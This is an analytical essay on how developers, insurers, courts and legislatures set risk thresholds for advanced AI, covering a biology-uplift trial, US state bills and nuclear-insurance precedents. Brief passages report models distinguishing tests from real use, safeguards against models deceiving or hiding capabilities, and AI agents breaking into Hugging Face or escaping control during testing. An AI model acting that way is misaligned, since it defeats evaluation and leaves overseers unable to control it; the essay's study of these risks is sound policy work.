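The 10% probability of danger before the test was already above the developer's cut-off, so the positive result does not change its decision to build the safeguards. The test is useful because a negative result would let the developer leave them out. If a missed danger cost more than 72 times as much as a needless safeguard, even a negative result would not justify leaving them out. Neither result would then change the decision, and the developer would do better to build the safeguards and spend the money on a more accurate test.

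The civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", amounts to treating *C* and *D* as equal, since a wrong decision against either side counts as equally bad. A 33% chance falls short of that standard, but a developer still couldn't safely ignore the positive result. Under the cost-benefit reasoning courts use for negligence, a one-in-three chance of a $100 million loss could easily justify a $5 million precaution. A court might find that the developer was careless to leave out the safeguards and still find it unproved that the model could do what the victim alleges.

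Further evidence could take the court past 50%. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5, which is 90% divided by 20%. A second positive result from a completely independent test would raise the probability from 33% to 69%. Two tests of the same model are rarely that independent, because both may have the same blind spot. The court also decides after an attack has happened, and what it learns about the attack may give it a higher starting estimate than the developer had. If it started at 30%, one positive result would raise that to 66%.

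The insurer needs a cut-off to decide whether to offer cover, but not to set the price. Its expected misuse claims are about 24 times higher after a positive result than after a negative one. The premium would rise by much less, because misuse is only one component of expected loss. If the insurer also expected $5 million a year in claims for wrong advice and leaked data, its total expected claims would be $15 million after a positive result, nearly three times the $5.4 million after a negative one.

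All three decisions are worse if the test is less sensitive than people think. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the international safety report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If sensitivity in the example fell from 90% to 60%, a negative result would still leave a 5.3% chance that the model is dangerous. The developer should then add safeguards whatever the result, and the insurer's misuse component would differ between positive and negative results by a factor of about five instead of 24.

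### Reading the biology trial in three ways

Developers, insurers and courts could each draw a different conclusion from the 2025 trial. In the main comparison by Hong and colleagues, the completion rate was 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79. Only nine people succeeded across both groups, so the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

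Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish, far more than did. At the success rate they observed without LLMs, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a developer counts any model that doubles those odds as dangerous, and treats the trial as a yes-or-no test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the developer started with a 10% probability that the model was dangerous, this negative result would lower it only to about 7%, still above the 4.8% cut-off.

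The trial provides more information than that, because many participants got part of the way. A larger share of the LLM group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and people with LLMs mastered cell culture about six days sooner. A pooled estimate, which uses more of the data, is that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with LLMs (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A cautious developer would look at the upper end of that interval. If its threshold were a doubling of success, the developer could not rule out that the models had crossed it. Fitting a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to the interval gives a roughly 13% chance of a doubling. That is well above a cut-off of 4.8%, so the developer would add safeguards, but it is also well below 50%, so a court would find the doubling unproved.

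Even 2.62 isn't a safe upper limit for a release decision. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because better tools and more practised users could get more out of the models. Participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

An insurer would use the whole distribution. Suppose it expects to pay $10 million a year for attacks by novices without AI, and that claims rise in proportion to the novices' success. At the central estimate of 1.42, LLMs add $4.2 million to expected annual claims. If the insurer charged for the upper end, it would add $16.2 million and probably lose the customer to a competitor. If it treated the lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect, it would charge nothing extra, which is too little on the best available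 estimate. It might still want extra capital, since the same distribution gives about a 13% chance that the added cost exceeds $10 million.

### When the risk has more than doubled

A court that accepted the trial as evidence would still have to decide whether a model caused a particular attack. Some American courts use a doubling-of-risk test for such questions, which developed mainly in cases about drugs and toxic substances, such as the litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin.

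Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 attempts at a task succeed without a model and 14 succeed with one. Ten of the 14 successes would have happened anyway, so the model accounts for four of them, or 29%. If *R* is the ratio of the two success rates, the probability of causation is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

The probability of causation exceeds 50% only when *R* is greater than 2. At the trial's central estimate of about 1.4, it is 29%, so a claimant relying on that figure alone would lose. At the upper end of the range, 2.62, it would be 62%, but a claimant normally has to prove the case on the best estimate.

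The victim's lawyer might look for a larger estimate. Applying the increase of 1.42 to each of the three core tasks and multiplying would give 2.9, which passes easily. But Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on completing all three tasks, and it was only 1.32, for a probability of causation of 24%. The lawyer could instead cite a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That ratio would give a probability of 76%, but it measures accuracy on computer tasks rather than the risk of injury. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares that result with the 2025 trial and suggests that LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

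The formula can also understate causation, because it assumes that everyone who would have succeeded alone still succeeds with the model. Suppose instead that the model's bad advice causes four of the original 10 to fail, while its good advice enables eight others to succeed. The total is again 14, so *R* is still 1.4, but the model has now caused eight of the 14 successes, or 57%. An average ratio does not measure how many people a model helped or how many it misled. Such a mix of help and harm could realistically happen, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models in the trial often gave incorrect advice.

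Evidence about the individual attacker would be better than any average. A court could examine an attacker's chats and notes much as Rodriguez and colleagues examined the participants'. If those records showed that the attacker had failed repeatedly at one step and then succeeded by following the model's instructions, the court might find causation even if the model had little effect on most people.

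### From laboratory success to attacks

Each of these calculations uses success at a laboratory task as a proxy for an attack, but the two are quite different. The trial's organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial was also not designed to measure how many people want to release a virus. An insurer that raised its estimate of attacks in proportion to laboratory success would be making a large assumption.

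In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The respondents' median estimate was a 0.3% chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

In a follow-up survey, respondents imagined that a repeat of the trial found 25% of novices succeeding with LLMs and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate only slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they don't measure the risk of misuse directly. They are also opinions, and those in the first survey varied enormously. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. But the answers suggest that informed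 people would not simply multiply outbreak risk by measured uplift.

The trial results had a modest effect on people's estimates. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. That seems a reasonable response to a small trial of models that companies have since replaced.

No newer trial of novices in a physical laboratory appears to have reported results by November 2026. Reflection is in the early stages of running such trials for more capable models. Forecasters in the follow-up survey expected 7% of an LLM group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found progress in 2026 models, which also cope better with poorly written questions, and this gives some reason to expect higher success rates.

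### Whether different cut-offs need different tests

Supporters of a common threshold can accept all of this and reply that different cut-offs do not require different tests. A doctor and a life insurer can use the same blood-pressure reading, even though the doctor may prescribe medicine once it passes a certain point and the insurer raises its premium gradually as it rises.

This is a good reply, and it fits how risk management already works. Ziosi and colleagues separate risk analysis, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which compares the results with criteria set in advance. Developers, insurers and courts could share much of the analysis and keep their own criteria. In the invented example, all three used the same test and needed to know its result, sensitivity and false-positive rate.

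Sharing also saves a lot of work. Participants in the 2025 trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 laboratory hours in total. If developers, insurers and litigants each ran their own trial, all three would probably be too small to detect an effect.

A shared result may also reduce disagreement. Before the 2025 results came out, the median virologist expected 30% of the internet group to finish and the median superforecaster expected 8%. After respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the results from that of the forecasts, but insurers and developers would probably benefit somewhat from arguing over the same data.

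For this to work, the developer has to share more than a label. A label such as "High" doesn't show whether the model scored just above the threshold or far above it, and a label applied as a precaution may mean only that the tests were inconclusive. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for evaluators to publish results question by question. That would help an insurer or court reanalyse them, although detailed results on weapons would have to go to a trusted body instead of the public.

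Current reports fall far short of this standard. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no model report met all the STREAM reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. Their study at Amazon shows what one test could record for several kinds of decision-maker. Technical experts scored each attack plan for accuracy and completeness, a separate group of security experts estimated the chance that the authorities would stop the attacker, and both groups estimated the chance of mass casualties. An insurer could use some of those estimates even though a release decision might depend only on whether the model had made the plans materially better. But the estimates are expert guesses about hypothetical attacks, so an insurer would want to discount them.

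The need for different cut-offs is, by itself, a poor argument for separate tests. Another objection to using one test for several decisions is that companies may behave differently towards a test that carries more consequences.

### When a test does not carry over

A shared test does fail when the second user needs information that nobody measured. The most common example is the difference between a model and a deployed system. To find out whether safeguards are necessary, a developer should test the model without them, as Hong and colleagues did. But the insurer covers losses from the system that customers use. If that system's safeguards stop 90% of misuse, expected claims after a positive result fall from $10 million to $1 million, and the original test does not measure that reduction.

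Gupta and colleagues explicitly present their results as evidence for decisions about safeguards and deployment, not as a description of how the deployed model behaves. An insurer would also need tests of the finished system and some idea of how often people try to misuse it. A court would need to know how the system behaved on the day of the attack, which could be several updates after the original tests.

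The insurer's test cannot replace the developer's either. If a deployed system refuses every dangerous request in a test, the insurer learns something useful about ordinary customers, but the developer learns little about what would happen if somebody stole the model's parameters and ran it without the refusals.

A test may also have the wrong participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices is weak evidence in a lawsuit over an attack by a biology graduate, whichever threshold the court applies.

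The comparison can be wrong for the second user too. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 covers only what the release would add. If five attackers a year switched from Kimi K3 to an equally helpful Beam, the number of attacks would stay the same and the release would look harmless by that measure. Reflection's insurer, however, would face five new potential claims a year. In court, Reflection might use the same comparison in its defence, arguing that the attackers would have succeeded with Kimi K3 anyway.

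The 2025 trial also did not isolate the effect of any single company's models. Participants in the LLM group could switch freely among three companies' models or use several at once, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. The results describe how access to all of these models affected novices. They do not show how much of the effect an insurer should attribute to the developer it covers, or whether the defendant's model in a court case was the one that helped.

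## Laws and bills that tie legal duties or protection to a line

A legislature can decide in advance which AI models and which harms the law should treat differently, instead of leaving courts to decide after an accident. The European Union and several American states have done this for the most advanced models. Most of their laws impose duties on developers, such as publishing and following a safety framework. Two bills, one in Illinois and one in California, also offered protection in lawsuits to developers that met safety conditions, which would have tied release and liability decisions together.

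### How large a harm must be

Developers, legislators and insurers use words like "severe" and "catastrophic" for very different amounts of harm. The table shows the smallest harm that counts for each, and whether a $400 million loss with no deaths or injuries would qualify.

| Definition | Smallest harm that counts | Is $400 million enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2), "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No, by a factor of hundreds |
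| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures as California | No |
| Illinois's SB 3444, "critical harm" | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Insurers' usual sense of "catastrophic" | Roughly hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |

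New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with the same figures as SB 3444 and later amended it to follow California's law more closely.

OpenAI's financial figure is at least a hundred times the states'. An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall well short of severe harm under OpenAI's. A developer that tracked only severe harms by OpenAI's definition might therefore overlook risks that California requires it to manage.

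Insurers have no single definition of a catastrophe. Property Claim Services, a unit of Verisk, counts a U.S. event as one once it expects insured property losses of at least $25 million, a far lower bar than the usual meaning given in the table. A loss of $400 million is large enough under either definition. It is also about eight times the highest limit on standalone AI policies, so a developer could suffer a loss that no such policy would fully cover and that no state would classify as catastrophic.

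The figures also measure different kinds of damage. OpenAI counts economic damage, which can include lost business. California and Illinois count damage to property, so a network failure that cost shops $1.5 billion in sales but destroyed nothing might not qualify.

The states also count only harm from certain causes. SB 53 covers harm from a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A $2 billion loss to users from a chatbot's bad investment advice would fall outside the definition, but an insurer would still have to pay any claims its policies covered.

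### Which developers, which risks and which harms

A law can use a numerical line to set which developers it covers, which risks they must manage, or which harms have legal effects. SB 53 and SB 3444 both use a figure of $1 billion, but for different purposes. In SB 53 it describes a risk that developers must plan for, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework even if nobody has been hurt. In SB 3444 it also describes an injury that has already happened, and helps determine whether the victims can sue.

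| Law or bill | Developers or models covered | Risks to manage | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks | Duties to assess and reduce risk, backed by fines |
| SB 53, California | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks | Penalties for breaking the developer's own framework |
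| SB 315, Illinois | Developers of such advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks | Yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| SB 3444, Illinois (bill) | Models above 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing cost | Critical harms | Immunity from lawsuits over critical harms |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the European line and below the Californian one, although its abilities are the same in both places.

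The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if other evidence shows similar capabilities.

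Once a model is in this class, its developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to do this. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and signing helps them show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of a model's capabilities, and can add other measures such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The Code doesn't set the capability level for each tier, so two signatories can choose different levels.

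California's SB 53 similarly lets large developers choose the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but requires them to describe those thresholds. None of the laws in the table sets its own dangerous-capability threshold, apart from the EU's broad comparison with the most advanced models.

Compute and revenue work well for deciding whom to regulate because a company can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an essay from June in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed combining a compute threshold with tests. A qualified third party would test every model above the threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research,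 and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

### The Illinois immunity bill

SB 3444 was the clearest attempt to make a release procedure decide liability as well. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

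- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a report at the time of release, summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about any risks it found.

The protocol would have had to cover testing, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, monitoring and the process for deciding when a model needs further assessment. It would also have had to state the developer's thresholds for critical risk and how the developer would tell whether a model had reached them.

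For each threshold, the bill required only an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may take". A company could therefore have set a very high threshold, committed to no specific action if a model reached it, and still qualified for immunity by following its protocol. Under the bill, a court could not have reviewed whether the threshold was sensible unless the choice was so poor that it amounted to recklessness.

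Under the definition, a harm was critical only if the model caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. Smaller harms, and harms caused in other ways, would have stayed under ordinary law.

This would have produced odd results near the line. Suppose a developer carelessly released an agent that broke into company networks on its own. If the agent destroyed $900 million of property, the owners could sue for all of it, but if it destroyed $1.2 billion, they could recover nothing from a developer that met the conditions. A safety measure that reduced the damage from $1.2 billion to $900 million would therefore raise the developer's liability from nothing to $900 million.

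Immunity under SB 3444 would have given developers a strong reason to publish a protocol and follow it. There is also a reasonable argument for some limit on liability, since no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, but that argument is weak at $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an estimate that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with that much funding could pay for many of the harms that the bill would have excused.

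The bill would also have let other governments' rules decide whether a developer qualified for immunity from liability in Illinois. If a company had a broadly similar protocol, the bill would have treated it as meeting the immunity conditions once it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's Code of Practice. An agreement giving an American federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation would have had the same effect. Because the European route required only an agreement to be bound, a company that signed up and then fell short could have argued that it was still immune, though a court might well have rejected such a generous reading.

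A developer could skip the protocol and report for a new model if it had already evaluated another model in a similar way and did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the two in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm. The developer's own judgement that nothing important had changed could therefore have affected whether victims could sue years later.

The bill would have changed what insurers owed, although it did not mention insurance. Liability insurers pay only what their customers legally owe, so a developer's insurer would have expected fewer claims for critical harms in Illinois even though the model was no less dangerous. The victims' own insurers would have been less likely to recover their payments from the developer.

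OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, called this a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reported that critics considered the bill unusually permissive. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. It had not advanced by June.

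### Audits without immunity

The same legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, in May, and Governor JB Pritzker reportedly signed it in July. It largely matches SB 53 in requiring big developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and update it every year. It adds an annual audit by an outside organisation. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes this audit duty as the first of its kind. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

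The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. State officials can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

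The audit would give insurers and courts an outside account of whether the company had kept its promises, which SB 3444 would not have provided. But it checks compliance with the law and the company's framework, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework perfectly even if the framework's thresholds were far too high.

A developer doesn't gain immunity from a good audit, and victims can't sue under SB 315 even if the audit is bad. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only public officials can enforce the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. An injured person would need a separate claim, such as negligence, and could try to use the audit report as evidence.

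OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. OpenAI may still have favored immunity, because supporting an audit requirement is compatible with wanting protection from lawsuits.

### Certification in return for protection

Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would receive protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models.

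Ball's approach has some advantages over SB 3444. A developer would have to satisfy an outside body instead of only following its own protocol, and private experts could update their requirements faster than a legislature could amend a law. The main danger is that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. Government oversight is meant to prevent this, but officials would need to understand the tests well enough to notice when a certifier had become too lenient.

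The two schemes would also protect developers in different situations. The table assumes that the developer was careless but not reckless and met all the conditions of each scheme.

| Incident | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a model's help to release a virus that kills 200 people | Protected | Protected |
| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Not protected, because people directed it | Protected |
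| The developer's own agents destroy $2 billion of property without human direction | Protected | Not protected, because no customer misused them |
| The same agents destroy $400 million of property | Not protected, because the loss is too small | Not protected |

The model could have the same capability level in all four cases. Ball's distinction makes more sense than the one in SB 3444, because a developer controls its own agents far better than it controls criminals. But it would still leave the victims of the cyberattack without a claim against a developer that was careless about safeguards, unless the certifier had noticed the problem first.

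California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's proposal. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including those from cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously or escape. It could have withdrawn a model's certificate if the model no longer met its requirements. Legislators reduced the bill's legal protection over successive versions, which are collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

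| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification at the time of the injury is a defence to liability |
| Next version | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim can rebut |
| Signed law | An audit is relevant to the case but does not decide it |

The first version would have let a certified developer defeat a claim even if the victim could show that the developer had been careless. The effect of the second version is harder to predict, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove a lack of reasonable care. It would have depended largely on how strong the evidence had to be to overcome the presumption.

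Legislators then removed the presumption and rewrote most of the bill. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write two kinds of standard, one for complying with existing law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final version drops the commission and gives its work to the Government Operations Agency, which must set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028.

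Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still has a small effect on liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified through the bill's new system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Nobody becomes liable solely for failing to meet such a standard, and no company has to undergo an audit.

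The clause probably changes little, because a judge might have admitted the audit as evidence of reasonable care anyway. The law covers audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could show that a developer had a proper procedure for testing its model, but it need not show how dangerous the model was. The clause also makes the fact of an audit relevant but does not specify the effect of a bad result, so a victim could presumably rely on it as well as the developer.

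SB 813 could still help build an AI auditing profession. The analysis for the California Assembly quotes business groups that described the industry as "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or rules of conduct. Under the bill, an applicant to become a verification organisation must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. A verification organisation can charge the companies it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on the result. An insurer or court would have better reason to trust a test from such an organisation than one from a developer alone.

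OpenAI supported the California bills on safety assessments and auditors in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. By then, SB 813 had lost both of its original protections for developers.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 also gives voluntary thresholds legal force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The first public argument over these duties began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect.

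OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex with its precautionary High designation in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides' claims in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model at the High level in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

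OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no sign of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

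Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's position depends on treating uncertainty about cyber capability differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It took the lack of proof about cyber capability as a reason to assume that the model might be dangerous. It admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy either, but relied on indirect tests and expert judgement to justify leaving out the safeguards. A company could defend this if the evidence against autonomy was much stronger than the evidence against cyber capability. But the framework did not state how certain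 OpenAI had to be about autonomy, so a court would have had no agreed standard to apply.

The dispute also shows a drawback of attaching legal duties to a precautionary label. If OpenAI had declined to call the model High, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. A company worried about penalties might be slower to apply such a label, or might write fewer specific promises into its framework. SB 53 limits the second option only slightly, because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law set a low floor, since it mainly required companies to choose a safety plan and be honest about it.

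California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A similar argument arose in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, a level that would have required stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical until Astra in September. If the state had sued over the July models under SB 53, a judge might have had to decide whether they met a definition OpenAI had written for its own use.

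Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September. It then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, which the California Department of Justice announced around the start of October (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

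The lawsuit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In California, unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, though California courts allow an unfair competition claim to be based on a breach of another law. The state can bring both claims without showing that the break-in caused $1 billion of damage or injured anyone.

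The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

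OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to the technical reports the company has published since the break-in and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

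## How nuclear power and terrorism insurance draw their lines

Nuclear power and terrorism insurance have a longer record than the AI laws and bills, which are too new to show how their thresholds would work after a disaster. Federal law has had special rules for compensating victims of nuclear accidents since 1957 and for insuring losses from terrorist attacks since 2002. Neither field uses one definition for safety, insurance and liability, although a court once used nuclear safety limits to decide whether a reactor's operators had broken their duty to the public.

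### Licensing and insuring a reactor

An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose safety rules for licensing include several radiation limits. The criteria for choosing sites, which the Commission traces to 1962, used a dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body over two hours at the plant's boundary, in the worst accident that seemed credible. The limit for members of the public during normal operation was far lower, at 0.5 rem a year in 1979, according to the Third Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *In re TMI* (1995). Operators also had to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", which in practice meant lower still.

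Insurance for the public follows different rules, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. The owner of each site with a large reactor buys the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer adds about $15 billion, for a total of about $15.5 billion. A possible 5% surcharge raises the total to $16.3 billion, compared with $13.4 billion in 2020. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything more.

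The second layer covers only reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts each. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would be excluded, even though their combined output is 462 megawatts, and would need at most $74 million of insurance. Generating capacity, like compute for AI, is easy to check in advance but only roughly indicates how much damage an accident could do.

### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

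Under the Price-Anderson Act, the companies involved in an accident also lose most of their legal defences if the commission finds that it was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To qualify, the accident must meet both parts of a test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, and each part can be met in more than one way.

| Part of the test | Any one of these is enough |
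|---|---|
| Substantial release | Someone offsite received, or could have received, more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin |
| | Contamination above set levels covers at least 100 square metres of offsite property |
| Substantial damage | Within 30 days, five or more people offsite die or go to hospital with clinical signs of injury from the material |
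| | One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million |
| | At least 50 people suffer $5,000 of damage each, and the total is at least $1 million |

The dollar amounts have not changed since 1968.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) explains that the finding frees claimants from having to prove negligence, prevents defendants from arguing that a claimant contributed to the injury, and gives claimants more time to sue. Claimants must still prove that they suffered harm, how much it cost and that the accident caused it.

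The commission decided against using its existing safety limits for this purpose because they include a large margin of safety. A release slightly above one of those limits is a cause for concern but probably won't injure many people. The whole-body dose in the test is 40 times the 1979 yearly limit for the public. The new figures only help determine which rules apply in court, and the commission warned that they do not mark the point at which radiation harms people.

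### What happened after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses. The commission told Congress in 2021 that the insurers had paid about $71 million in total, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses.

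In April 1980, more than a year after the accident, the commission ruled that the accident had not been an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Its staff had calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever exposure was highest. Even this person's estimated doses were 4 to 25 times lower than the test required. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem.

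Lawyers for local residents argued that a hypothetical child who stayed downwind at the site boundary throughout 43 days of iodine releases would have received a thyroid dose high enough to meet the test. The commission rejected the scenario as unrealistic, though its own hypothetical person was hardly realistic either. Both sides were working with measurable quantities, but they could still disagree because the test included the words "could have been".

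The commission made no finding about damage because the accident had already failed the first part of the test, which required a substantial release of radiation. When it wrote the test, the commission had thought that substantial damage was extremely unlikely without such a release. Three Mile Island showed that an accident could cause heavy losses through evacuation while releasing little radiation. The compensation alone came to more than eight times the test's $5 million threshold for damage. The rules count the cost of reasonable protective action as damage, but the commission doubted that Congress had meant to include losses that did not result from a substantial release.

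Insurance payments did not depend on this finding, so the evacuees received money within days. They would have received nothing under a scheme that paid only for extraordinary nuclear occurrences.

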